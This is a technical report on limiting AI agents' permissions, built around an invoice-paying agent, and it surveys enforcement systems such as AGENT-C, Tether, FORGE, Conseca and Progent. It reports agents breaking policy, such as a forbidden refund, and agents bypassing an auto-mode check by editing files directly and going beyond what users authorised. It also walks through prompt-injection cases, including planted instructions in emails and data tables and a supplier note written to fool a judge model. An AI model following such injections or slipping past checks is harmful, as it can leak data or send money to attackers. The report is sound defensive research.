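| A | Reads email only from trusted senders | It never reaches the model |
| B | Works in a test environment with no sensitive data | The agent has nothing valuable to reveal |
| C | Sends email only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The data cannot reach the attacker |

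The invoice agent starts with all three properties, because it reads documents that outsiders wrote, uses the firm's accounts and makes payments. The list of known suppliers restricts property C, much as a list of trusted recipients would. If the agent can edit the bank details on that list, the list does little to limit where payments go.

### What a session has already read

A planted instruction stays in the model's context after the agent closes the page it came from. The enforcement point must therefore track what the agent has read during the session, as well as which tools it has now. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's web page, loses web access, and then gains access to payroll and email. It never has all three kinds of access at once, but the stranger's text can still lead it to email the payroll to somebody.

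Meta therefore applies its rule to a whole session and lets an agent change properties only in ways that break this chain. For example, an agent can browse the web and send requests, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens any internal system. It can't regain that ability later in the session, because it would then have all three properties. The count starts again in a new session, where the model has no earlier text.

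Neither Willison's warning nor Meta's rule would have protected the key at Brown. That agent had private data and a way to publish it, but no untrusted content was involved, so it had only two of the three properties. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not protect against agents' own mistakes.

### Order rules and AGENT-C

Some combinations of actions are safe in one order and unsafe in another. For example, a customer-service agent may look up a purchase only after it has identified the customer. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AGENT-C, a system that enforces such rules.

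A developer builds a specification from a few basic forms. The most useful is *Before*(*P*, *φ*, *Q*, *ψ*), which requires that whenever the agent calls tool *P* and condition *φ* holds, the agent has called tool *Q* earlier, at a time when condition *ψ* held. The condition *ψ* can compare the two calls. In the customer-service example, *P* fetches an order, *Q* finds a customer by email address, and *ψ* requires that *Q* found a customer who owns the order.

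AGENT-C keeps a *trace*, a list of every call with its inputs, its output and any relevant facts about the firm's records just before the call. It then checks each new call as follows:

1. The model proposes a call.
2. AGENT-C looks up any facts in the records that the rules mention, such as how the customer originally paid.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace.
4. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, looks for some way to continue the trace that satisfies every rule.
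5. If there is one, the call goes ahead. Otherwise AGENT-C discards the call, and the model tries again up to a fixed number of times.

For the invoice agent, the firm could require that before any payment to an account number the agent entered, there must be a confirmation naming the same supplier and the same number. The check would work like this:

| Proposed action | Relevant earlier actions | Result |
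|---|---|---|
| Change supplier 7's account from 111 to 222 | None needed | Allowed |
| Pay supplier 7 at account 222 | No confirmation | Refused |
| The manager confirms account 222 for supplier 7 | None needed | Recorded |
| Pay supplier 7 at account 222 | Confirmation of 222 | Allowed |
| Change supplier 7's account from 222 to 333 | None needed | Allowed |
| Pay supplier 7 at account 333 | Confirmation of 222 only | Refused |

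The confirmation has to include the account number. If it named only the supplier, a confirmation of account 222 would also satisfy the rule for account 333. The confirmation also has to come from the manager. Kamath and colleagues tested an agent with a tool that records the user's approval in the trace, but an agent could presumably call such a tool without asking anyone.

A rule about what must happen after an action is harder to enforce. AGENT-C can express the rule that an agent must close every file it opens, but opening a file does not break the rule, because the agent may still close it later. If the agent tries to finish with a file open, AGENT-C can end the session with an error, but the file stays open. Doshi and colleagues' rule that notifications must directly follow a change to an event has the same weakness. AGENT-C also cannot express that rule exactly, because its language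 cannot refer to the next call.

### Compliance and task completion

Kamath and colleagues tested AGENT-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, 115 in retail and 50 for an airline, in which a language model plays the customer. They also wrote 17 tasks for each setting in which the customer wants something that the policy forbids. The results for two leading models of 2025 on the ordinary tasks were:

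| Model and setting | Complied with the policy, without AGENT-C | With AGENT-C | Completed the task within the policy, without AGENT-C | With AGENT-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

AGENT-C's design nearly guarantees the 100% compliance, since it discards any call that would break an encoded rule. The slight increase in completed tasks is more informative. After a refusal, an agent can often do what it should have done first, such as ask the customer to identify herself. The gain was larger for a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, whose completion rate on the retail tasks rose from 25.5% to 53.3%.

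The results for forbidden requests show why the firm shouldn't rely on the policy in the agent's instructions. Without AGENT-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 5 of the 17 retail tasks. In one task, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded the refund through PayPal, and the model tried to send it there although its instructions prohibited this. With AGENT-C, no model carried out any harmful request, but the checks made Qwen3-32B take 44% longer on ordinary tasks.

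### Tracking where data goes

Rules on the order of actions usually name particular tools, but an agent can move the same data in many ways. It might copy a file twice, put the contents in a report, and send the report with a program it has just written. An *information-flow rule* applies to the data instead. Each file or message has a label, such as "public" or "sensitive", and anything made from it gets the same label.

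*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that run shell commands. The system, also called Tether, first runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back any network requests. It records which files the command reads and writes, and works out the effect on the labels. If the policy allows everything the command did, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

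Tether also keeps a label *T* for everything the agent has read so far. With "public" ranked below "sensitive", and leaving out some detail about folders, the main updates are:

- When the agent reads file *f*, *T* becomes max(*T*, label of *f*).
- When it writes to file *f*, the label of *f* becomes max(label of *f*, *T*).
- When it copies *f* to *g*, *g* gets the label of *f*, and *T* stays the same because the contents never reach the model.

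In the paper's example, a company's server inventory is sensitive and a status report is public. The agent uploads the report to an outside site, which Tether allows. It then copies the inventory over the report, which makes the report sensitive. When the agent runs the same upload command, Tether refuses it. Copying the inventory through several temporary files makes no difference, because each copy gets the sensitive label.

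A rule like this would have prevented the leak at Brown if somebody had labelled the configuration file as sensitive. The copy in the new project would have counted as sensitive too, so the agent could not have published it. The rule applies whether or not an attacker is involved.

Tether cannot track what a program does with data internally, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the data as having passed between them, which causes some false alarms. In tests on two sets of recorded programming tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. Its scope excludes attacks that pass data through databases or background programs that Tether does not trace, though Tether can refuse all contact with them. It also excludes harmful actions that break no rule about data, such as paying for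 the broken chairs, since every piece of data in that payment goes where it should.

### Rules over a graph of events

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which records an agent's messages, tool calls and results in a graph to show how each may have influenced later ones. An arrow runs from each event to any event that used it. Policies are written in Datalog, a logical language for querying databases. FORGE can also use a language model to translate a policy from ordinary English into Datalog, but the model may omit or invent a condition, so somebody has to check the translation.

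One main rule covers the lethal trifecta. It denies an action that sends something outside if the action is tainted and carries a secret. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and secrets spread in the same way. Suppose an agent reads a vendor's document containing a planted instruction, then reads a secret internal file, then tries to email a stranger. FORGE traces the email's dependencies back to both the document and the file, and blocks the email. The rule would allow the same email if it depended only on the vendor's document.

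When several agents work at once, a graph is more useful than a chronological list of events. If one agent reads a secret file a second before an unrelated agent sends an email, the two events might look connected in the list, but the graph would not link them.

Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to compare two policies on AgentDojo. They ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, each five times, with an agent that used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. One policy came from FIDES, an earlier information-flow system, and blocks any consequential action once the agent's context contains untrusted content. The other, a *provenance policy*, checks whether the user requested the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. In all the runs below, the harness also repeated the user's request after each set of tool results, which is a mild defence.

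| Additional defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A list of tools chosen for each task | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The two information-flow policies stopped nearly the same share of attacks, but the provenance policy let the agent complete almost twice as many ordinary tasks. The invoice agent, for example, has to open an invoice that an outsider wrote before it can pay, so the stricter policy would block every payment. A provenance policy could allow the payment if the manager asked for it and the account number came from the firm's own records. The provenance policy still prevented the agent from completing about a quarter of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise complete, while the simple tool list blocked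 far fewer tasks and stopped most attacks.

### Combinations nobody listed

An agent with 40 tools has 780 possible pairs of tools and 9,880 possible sets of three, even ignoring order, so nobody will review them all. Rules about properties, such as the Rule of Two, cover many combinations at once, but they miss kinds of harm that their writers did not anticipate. For example, FORGE's rule for the trifecta would not block the key at Brown, because the rule applies only to tainted actions.

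The firm could refuse every combination that no rule explicitly allows, but it would then have to list the legitimate ones, and there are many of those too. A compromise is to put a condition on the last step before serious harm. In one of Palumbo and colleagues' case studies, a programming agent cannot publish code until security tools have checked every recent edit, including one tool that searches for secrets such as keys. This rule applies however a key got into the code, but the search tool still has to recognise the key.

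### Wrong labels

All of these rules depend on accurate descriptions of data and tools. The user at Brown presumably did not consider an ordinary configuration file secret, and an information-flow rule would have treated it as public unless somebody had labelled it otherwise. Doshi and colleagues observe that labels are laborious to assign by hand and unreliable when a program infers them. They propose that tool providers supply the labels. One possible label would be "unsure", which would make the system ask the user.

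Providers can also be wrong about what their tools do. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool whose description mentions only writing a file, but whose code also logs the tool's name and the length of the text for usage statistics. This logging may leak private data if the user is working on closed-source code. A firm that trusted the description would leave the logging out of the tool's label, so no combination rule could account for it. Adam and colleagues propose using a program to analyse the tool's code and list its effects, then restricting each effect while the tool runs. They have tried this on one real tool server. A remote provider would also have to prove that it runs the code the program analysed.

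Labelling too much as sensitive or untrusted is safer but makes the agent less useful, as the results for the FIDES policy show.

### Work spread across agents and sessions

Suppose the firm uses one agent to maintain supplier records and another to pay invoices. The first changes a supplier's account number, and the second sends a payment to the new account. If the enforcement point keeps a separate record for each agent, neither record contains both actions, and the rule never applies. The same happens if one agent changes the number in September and pays in October in a new session. A new session clears the model's text, but the thief's account number is still in the supplier records.

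Shared memory causes a similar problem. Palumbo and colleagues examine OpenClaw, a personal agent that several people can use through different messaging channels. Each person has a separate conversation, but the agent adds facts from a shared memory to every conversation, so something one person tells it can reach another.

FORGE can track influence between agents and stop an approval from carrying over where it should not. In a test with several agents researching drug safety, each new agent session needed its own approval before it could read official drug labels. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved requests in 15 trials. With FORGE, they made none and still answered all 15 questions correctly. But FORGE only tracks actions that pass through the software it monitors. If an agent opens a network connection some other way, or a tool starts several tasks that FORGE does not monitor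 separately, the graph can be incomplete.

The simplest remedy for the invoice agent is to keep the history with the supplier's record. If each account number has a note of who entered it and who confirmed it, the enforcement point can check the note no matter which agent makes the payment or when.

### Jobs that need the forbidden pair

The combination of actions that permits theft is also part of the job, because suppliers do change banks and somebody then has to update their details and pay them. When an agent needs all three properties, Meta calls for supervision, but it concedes that this suits some uses badly, such as background work where stopping for a person is disruptive. It also warns that users may approve requests blindly.

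A narrower rule requires less supervision. If two suppliers change banks in a month, the rule on account numbers the agent entered requires two confirmations, and the manager has time to call each supplier on a phone number the firm already had. If the firm instead required approval for every payment after the agent had read an outsider's document, the manager would get 40 requests a month, nearly all for genuine invoices, and would probably soon stop reading them.

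## Turning a stated purpose into limits

The finance manager typed "pay this month's approved supplier invoices" and didn't mention a supplier list, a £60,000 cap or a rule about new account numbers. Somebody has to work out these limits from the instruction and their knowledge of the firm.

| Part of the instruction | Limit | Source of the details |
|---|---|---|
| "pay" | The payment function, on the account for suppliers | The bank's list of functions |
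| "this month's" | Invoices dated October | The calendar |
| "approved" | An approval mark on the invoice | The accounting records |
| "supplier" | 25 account numbers | The supplier records |
| "invoices" | The amount must match the invoice | The invoice |
| Not mentioned | Permission to read invoices and look up bank details | Knowledge of how people do the job |
| Not mentioned | The £60,000 cap and the rule about new account numbers | Knowledge of what can go wrong |

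The last two rows are the hardest to fill in because a forgotten cap goes unnoticed, whereas a forgotten permission shows up on the agent's first call.

A firm can turn a stated purpose into limits by hand, by role, with a classifier trained to do it, or with a language model that writes a new policy for each task.

### Limits written by hand or by role

Writing limits by hand suits the invoice agent because its instruction is the same every month. A general office assistant gets a different instruction every time, so a firm that writes the assistant's limits by hand needs one policy that covers every instruction.

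Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, tested two such policies on an agent with access to files and email. They gave it 20 tasks that required some judgement, such as emailing a backup of a user's important files. With no policy, the agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks. With a policy that forbade all changes, it completed none, since every task involved writing something. A policy that allowed everything except deletion let the agent complete 12.2 tasks, but did not stop it from following an emailed instruction to forward messages about security vulnerabilities.

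Limits by role give everyone in a department the permissions that the department's work might require. Firms settled on this compromise for employees because changing a person's access for each task takes too much time. That reason doesn't apply to agents, because an agent's task arrives as text that a program can process in well under a second.

### Predicting permissions from a task description

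Noyan measured how much access agents still have under role limits and how much of it a classifier can remove. The study tested a three-layer design that Noyan had proposed in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. In this design, an agent gets a permission only if its department's role allows it, a classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no rule forbidding certain pairs of permissions removes it.

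The data consist of 600 tasks at an invented company with six departments. A language model generated the tasks and labelled each with the permissions it needs from a set of 15. Independent expert labels agreed almost completely. Each permission has a weight of 3, 2 or 1 for high, medium or low risk, and the 15 weights total 31.

Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks and kept 100 for testing. Training took about 14 minutes. For each permission, the model produces a confidence between 0 and 1 that the task needs it, and the system grants the permission if the confidence reaches a threshold. Noyan recommends thresholds of 0.8 for high-risk permissions, 0.6 for medium-risk and 0.4 for low-risk, so that the agent gets dangerous permissions only when the model's confidence is fairly high.

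| Layers in use | Weighted exposure removed | Tasks missing a permission they need |
|---|---|---|
| None (all 15 permissions) | 0% | 0% |
| Role limits | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role limits and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| Role limits, classifier and prohibited pairs | 84.4% | 23% |

Role limits alone leave most of the exposure in place. For example, an agent in the Finance department keeps permissions with a total weight of 19 out of 31. Adding role limits to the classifier gains only 0.2 points, and that gain comes from two tasks that lost a permission they needed.

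The 84.4% counts every permission removed, including the necessary ones, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The classifier leaves an average of 4.89 units per task, of which 0.53 are unneeded, so the tasks must need at least 4.36 units on average. A system that kept every necessary permission could therefore remove at most about 86% of the exposure. The classifier is already close to that figure, and its main fault is that it blocks about a fifth of legitimate tasks.

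Before running the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for using the system in a real firm. Fewer than 10% of tasks could be missing a permission, and precision (the share of grants that tasks needed, averaged over the permissions) had to be at least 0.90. No setting met both. At the recommended thresholds, the small model had a precision of 0.915 but left 21% of tasks missing a permission. Claude Haiku 4.5, the general-purpose model Noyan used for comparison, still left 10% of tasks missing a permission at its loosest setting, where its precision fell to 0.697.

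The most useful improvement came from replacing the classifier's decisions about external email with a fixed list of allowed recipients. With this change, Noyan raised precision to 0.940 and reduced the share of tasks given too few permissions to 18%. Much of the remaining over-granting involved one broad permission, to read the database, which covers both harmless and sensitive records. The under-grants were spread over twelve permissions and had no comparable fix.

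This is a single-author study of an invented company. All 600 tasks are legitimate, so the results do not show how the classifier would respond to an attack. The training and test tasks come from the same six departments, so accuracy might be lower in a new one. With only 100 test tasks, the true rate behind the 21% could plausibly be from 14% to 30%.

### The cost of a blocked task

At the 0.8/0.6/0.4 thresholds, the small model leaves an average of 0.53 units of unneeded permissions per task and blocks 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaves 0.91 units and blocks 14%. Which is better depends on how harmful a blocked task is compared with unneeded permissions. Noyan does not estimate this, so the following calculation is this report's own.

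Let each unit of over-grant cost 1 and each blocked task cost *k*. The average cost per task is then

- 0.53 + 0.21 × *k* for the small model
- 0.91 + 0.14 × *k* for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The two are equal when 0.07 × *k* = 0.38, which gives *k* ≈ 5.4.

| Cost of a blocked task (*k*) | Small model | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| 5.4 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 2.63 | 2.31 |

Since an unneeded high-risk permission counts as 3 units, Haiku is the better choice only if blocking a task is worse than granting almost two such permissions. If *k* is above 7, the firm should loosen Haiku's thresholds further, to 0.7/0.5/0.3, where it leaves 1.12 units and blocks 11% of tasks.

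Suppose the firm thinks that each unit of over-grant costs it £2 per task, allowing for how rarely anyone would exploit it. The break-even cost of a blocked task is then about £11. A late invoice that a clerk can sort out in five minutes probably costs less than that, so the stricter model is better. A blocked payroll run would cost far more. The £2 estimate is weak, since few firms know how often an attacker will find and use a spare permission. The break-even cost also depends on a difference of only seven tasks out of 100. If the real difference were four, the break-even cost would rise to 9.5 units of over-grant, or £19.

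### Prohibited pairs and legitimate work

Noyan's third layer consists of three rules, each forbidding a pair of permissions. An agent that can read the database may not also make web requests or send external email, and one that can read uploaded files may not make web requests. A department is exempt from a database rule if its written duties require that pair of permissions. When Noyan removed the exemptions, the rules took effect on 7 of the 100 test tasks and wrongly removed a permission in 6 of them.

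With the exemptions in place, the small model never granted a forbidden pair, so the rules had nothing to remove. Noyan then tested the rules as a fallback for when the classifier fails or an attacker bypasses it. In that case, an agent holds every permission its role allows, and the rules remove one from each forbidden pair.

| Department | Weighted role permissions removed | Legitimate tasks blocked |
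|---|---|---|
| Data and Analytics | 13.6% | 28 of 90 (31.1%) |
| Security | 11.5% | 20 of 90 (22.2%) |
| Engineering | 11.5% | 9 of 150 (6.0%) |
| The other three | 0% | 0% |

All 28 blocked tasks in Data and Analytics needed web requests, and none needed to read an uploaded file. But every department's role includes reading uploaded files, so the forbidden pair of permissions was always present and the agents always lost web requests. Across the three departments, 56 of the 57 blocked tasks would never have used both permissions. A rule that blocked one permission only after the agent had used the other would have allowed those 56. Noyan recommends this rule but did not test it.

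### Conseca

A classifier like Noyan's chooses from a fixed list of permissions. A language model can also write limits on the inputs to each function, such as who may receive an email. Tsai and Bagdasarian built Conseca, a system that does this for each new task, in five steps:

1. The developer decides which information to trust, such as the date, the user's name, known email addresses and the names of folders. An attacker should not be able to alter this information easily.
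2. A language model receives the user's request, the trusted information, a description of the tools and some example policies. It does not see the contents of emails or files.
3. For each function, the model writes whether the agent may call it, a pattern that each input must match, and a reason in plain English.
4. The user can review the policy, if the developer has chosen to offer this.
5. An ordinary program compares each of the agent's calls with the policy. If it refuses a call, it returns the reason so that the agent can try something else.

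One model writes the policy and a separate model runs the agent. An instruction planted in an email may mislead the agent, but it cannot change the policy, because the model that writes it never receives the email.

In one example, Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer any urgent ones. The policy forbids deleting email and allows sending email from Alice to work addresses if the subject contains "urgent". The stated reason is that the recipient must be a listed work user, but the pattern matches any address containing "@work.com". The policy would therefore allow email to a colleague who is not on the list, or to an outside address such as bob@work.com.example.org. Someone who reviewed only the reason would approve a wider limit than they intended. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that the reasons and patterns agree.

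With Conseca, the agent completed an average of 12.0 of the 20 tasks, almost as many as under the policy that forbade only deletion. It refused to forward the security emails in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the requests in urgent emails. These are early results from one planted email and a 2024 model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Tsai and Bagdasarian identify two fundamental limitations. A policy is only as good as the policy-writing model's understanding of the user's preferences, of social norms and of the task. Because the model is given only trusted information, it also cannot predict what an agent will need for a request like "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the design assumes the policy-writing model is safe, and that a compromised agent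 could plan its way around the policy. Conseca also checks each action separately, so an agent that is allowed to send one email is able to send thousands.

### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, deal with tasks whose details emerge only as the agent works. A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools, and Progent refuses any call that the policy does not explicitly allow. After each call, Progent does the following:

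1. A model decides whether the call could have produced information that matters to the policy. It does not see the result at this stage, so a planted instruction in the result cannot influence the decision.
2. If the answer is yes, the model sees the result and proposes a new policy.
3. A solver compares the two policies. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. If *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), the new policy *P*′ allows nothing new, and Progent adopts it automatically.
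4. If *P*′ allows even one new call, it is an expansion, and Progent adopts it only with approval.

In an example from Progent, a user asks an agent to do what Alice requests in an email with the subject "TODOs for the week". The initial policy allows only a search for that email. Alice wants a summary of recent messages posted on the chat service Slack, so the model proposes permission to read messages and post on Slack, which is an expansion of the policy. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model restricts posts to that name, and Progent adopts this restriction automatically. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If the model follows it and proposes permission to send email, the solver classifies the change as an expansion and the approver can refuse it.

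Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB, another collection of attacks on agents. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, both ran the agent and wrote the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rates were 70.3% and 3.9%. Progent had little effect on the number of tasks completed. It also helped newer or specially trained models, which resist more attacks on their own. With Claude Sonnet 4 running the agent, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

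Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing in the main tests, and the low attack success rates came from models writing fairly tight policies. The initial policy without updates reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to read. But a person who approves nearly everything, as users did in the vendor's report that Parkinson and colleagues cite, would get results closer to those of the automatic setting.

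Progent assumes that the user's request is honest and clear. It also isn't designed to stop attacks that use only the permissions a task needs, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one seller's product. The same is true of the payment for the broken chairs, because the agent needs permission to pay that supplier.

### Models as authors of permission sets

AgentDojo mostly measures whether an attack succeeds, not whether a policy is as tight as it could be. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan et al., 2026) tests tightness more directly with AuthBench, a set of 120 command-line tasks. A model receives a task and a description of the computer, then lists the files that an agent may read, change or run. *DelegationBench* (2026), a later test of whether agents ask before acting, describes AuthBench's scoring as measuring sufficiency (no under-grants)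 and tightness (no over-grants).

The leading models often wrote policies that left out files the task required and also included files that no step used, some of them sensitive. Shifting a threshold, as in Noyan's study, could correct a model that is only too cautious or only too generous, but it cannot fix both errors at once. More reasoning did not help either. It made some models more consistent in granting too much access and others more consistent in granting too little.

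Yan and colleagues suspect that the difficulty lies in finding everything the task needs while also rejecting everything it doesn't, so they split the work into two steps. A model first simulates the task step by step and lists all the access the task might require. It then checks whether the task needs each entry and how sensitive that entry is. This raised success on tasks involving sensitive files by up to 15.8% for models that had granted too little access, and reduced successful attacks for every model they tested.

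The firm can also test a policy by experiment. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes one permission at a time and reruns the task in a restricted environment. If the output still passes its tests, the task did not need that permission. This test has a complication similar to the one in testing the physician's referral for redundancy. If the invoice agent can find a supplier's bank details in either of two files, each file will appear unnecessary, but removing both would stop the payments.

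An even tighter approach is to derive the exact calls a task requires. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAuth, which uses the user's wording to determine which calls each service should expect and ties each value in a call to its proper source. For the invoice agent, the bank would expect 40 particular payments and no others. Microsoft's summary, *PAuth*, reports that the system completed every legitimate test task without extra permissions and raised a warning in every attack. However, the test set includes both vague tasks and versions reworded to be precise. PAuth is supposed to ask the user before it allows the calls in a vague task. The user has to help turn the purpose into limits by writing a more exact instruction.

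### Judging each action against the purpose

All these methods produce fixed limits that a program can apply without further judgment. A system can instead give a model the stated purpose and have it judge, before each action, whether the action fits. Such a model could catch the payment for the broken chairs, which passes every fixed check, if it could read the delivery records and the manager's notes.

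The "intent-based authorization" that Sinha and Zaharia describe in *Permission isn't purpose* applies a fixed rule to each tool. In Omnigent, a system for controlling agents, the user describes the purpose, the agent drafts a policy from it, and the user approves the policy. In their demonstration, an agent has to check the quality of a table of customer data and post a summary. A note planted in the table tells it to give an outside "auditor" access, which its credentials permit. The policy allows reading the table, requires approval for posting the summary and forbids granting access, so the attack fails. Such rules can be checked without knowing the agent's purpose, but they cannot catch misuse of an allowed tool. Sinha and Zaharia acknowledge that the intent controls which actions run, "not what flows through the allowed ones".

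Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to judge individual actions. Anthropic has reported that auto mode misses 17% of the actions it should stop and wrongly stops 0.4% of harmless ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 requests that were clear about the goal but vague about its scope, such as which files to clean up. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

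Part of the reason is that auto mode does not examine edits to files within the project, which made up 36.8% of the actions. When the usual command for a cleanup was unavailable, agents often edited the files directly, avoiding the check. But auto mode also missed 70.3% of the excessive actions that it did examine, and wrongly stopped 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests and do not regard their results as contradicting Anthropic's. If the invoice agent's judge wrongly stopped 0.4% of payments, it would delay one legitimate invoice about every six months, compared with about 13 a month at 31.9%.

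The results partly support this kind of judgement. Auto mode stopped about three in ten of the excessive actions it examined, while a tool list that allowed the same commands would have stopped none. But the manager cannot predict which excessive actions it will stop. A judge's verdict depends on another model's interpretation of the purpose, which is no easier to verify than the agent's own. If both models come from the same company, they may well misinterpret the same instruction in the same way.

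The text a judge reads can also mislead it. For example, a supplier could write on the invoice that replacement chairs arrived on 3 October and payment is now due. Classifiers and policy-writing models have the same weakness if an attacker can influence the description of the task. Noyan expects the classifier to grant too much in that case, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated request can produce a wider grant than the user intended. This could easily happen if the manager pastes a supplier's email into the instruction.

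Judging an agent's written responses is a particularly poor way to predict what it will do. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a model to judge whether agents' written responses to 600 attacks went along with the attacker, then ran the same attacks on agents with working tools. Of the 347 cases in which an agent caused harm, 291 had passed the written check. Since about 85% of all responses passed, harm was roughly as common among those that passed as among those that failed. The two tests used separate runs, so some agents may have behaved differently the second time.

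### Judgement within fixed limits

A firm can combine fixed limits with a model's judgement. If the fixed limits allow a set of actions *F* and the judge allows a set *J*, an agent that needs approval from both can take only the actions in *F* ∩ *J*. An attacker who completely fools the judge is still limited to *F*, as if there were no judge. The invoice agent's worst-case exposure stays at £60,000, and the judge may also stop the payment for the chairs.

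This works only if the judge can refuse actions but never permit one that the fixed limits refuse. Omnigent combines policies this way. A single refusal is final, and the agent cannot remove or weaken a policy. Progent lets a firm write general rules for every task, which are checked before the model's policy. The model's policy can neither permit what these rules forbid nor restrict what they explicitly allow. A firm that wants both to limit the agent should therefore write its general rules as prohibitions.

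Combining limits with a judge increases refusals. In Noyan's study, role limits blocked 2% of tasks, the classifier blocked 21%, and together they blocked 23%. A judge with many false alarms could make a well-designed set of limits unusable. It may therefore be better for the judge to refer doubtful actions to a person than to refuse them, provided there are few enough for the person to read.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) divides the work differently. Before the agent is in use, a model drafts the rules from descriptions of the tools, ordinary tasks and past failures. A solver searches for cases where the rules would permit an action that breaks a security requirement, and administrators review the result. While the agent works, a model answers only narrow questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an account number came from an untrusted source. The rules then determine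 whether the action goes ahead. ActGov reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo with little loss of completed tasks. The model can still answer a narrow question wrongly, but people can check that answer against the records, which they cannot do with a general verdict that a payment "fits the purpose".

For the invoice agent, the firm could write the supplier list, the cap and the rule about new account numbers by hand, since they rarely change. A model could turn each month's instruction into a list of 40 invoice numbers for the manager to check. A second model could compare each invoice with the delivery records and hold any doubtful payment until the manager has seen it. If the supplier's note about replacement chairs fools the second model, the firm pays £1,200 too early, but the supplier still can't collect more than the invoice amount or change where the money goes.

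## Enforcing limits outside the agent

The firm now has a supplier list, a £60,000 cap and a rule about new account numbers, and must decide where to apply them. Suppose the model asks to pay £1,200 to account 222 for invoice 118. The request passes through several systems on its way to the supplier, and each has different information about it.

| Place | Information available there | What it misses |
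|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Everything the model has read, including the manager's wording | Nothing in a prompt can refuse a request |
| Harness | Function, payee, amount, invoice number and earlier tool calls | Connections that a program opens without using a tool |
| Credential issuer | The agent, its principal and its task, before work starts | Each payment made with the credential |
| Network | Destination and volume of all traffic sent through it | Payee and amount, which encryption normally hides |
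| Bank | Credential, payee, amount, balance and earlier payments | The invoice, the approval mark and anything the agent has read |

A prompt can state a subtle rule such as "don't pay for damaged goods", but a model that misreads the rule or follows a planted instruction will still send the payment request. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock writes that "a boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary" and uses the prompt to express intent, never to enforce a limit.

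The harness can compare the account with the supplier list and the amount with the invoice. It must then send exactly the request it checked, because otherwise another program could change the account number before the request leaves. Silverlock's design therefore freezes the complete request before checking it.

The credential issuer can make a credential expire when the task ends, and can tie it to a secret key so that a thief who copies only the credential cannot use it. DPoP, one standard for tying credentials to keys, requires a signed proof with each request. The proof covers the type of request and the address it goes to, but not the body. Since a payment request would normally put the payee and amount in the body, the same proof would fit a payment with any payee or amount.

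Several enforcement points are safer than one if they fail independently. If a software bug lets a request past the harness, the network's rules should still apply to it. But if the harness and the network take their rules from the same database, a fault there can disable both, so Silverlock requires them to refuse requests when the shared system fails.

Rules that depend on what the agent has read also need careful timing. Suppose the invoice agent may open the payroll file, but then loses every outside connection except the one to the bank. If the harness delivers the file before the network has closed the other connections, the agent could send it out through one of them. In Silverlock's design, the harness holds the file until every enforcement point has confirmed the new restriction.

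### Every route to the money

A limit restricts an agent only on the routes where something enforces it. Saltzer and Schroeder's general principle of *complete mediation* requires a system to check every access to every object.

The effect on the firm's exposure is easy to calculate. If the account holds *B* and the agent can reach it by several routes with separate monthly caps *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on, the worst-case exposure in a month is

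*E* = min(*B*, *M*₁ + *M*₂ + …),

where a route without a cap counts as infinite. Suppose the harness caps the payment tool at £60,000, but last year's payment program left a working bank key in a settings file that the agent can read. The second route has no cap, so the exposure is the whole £500,000. The cap on the payment tool is still correct and still works, but the agent does not have to use that tool.

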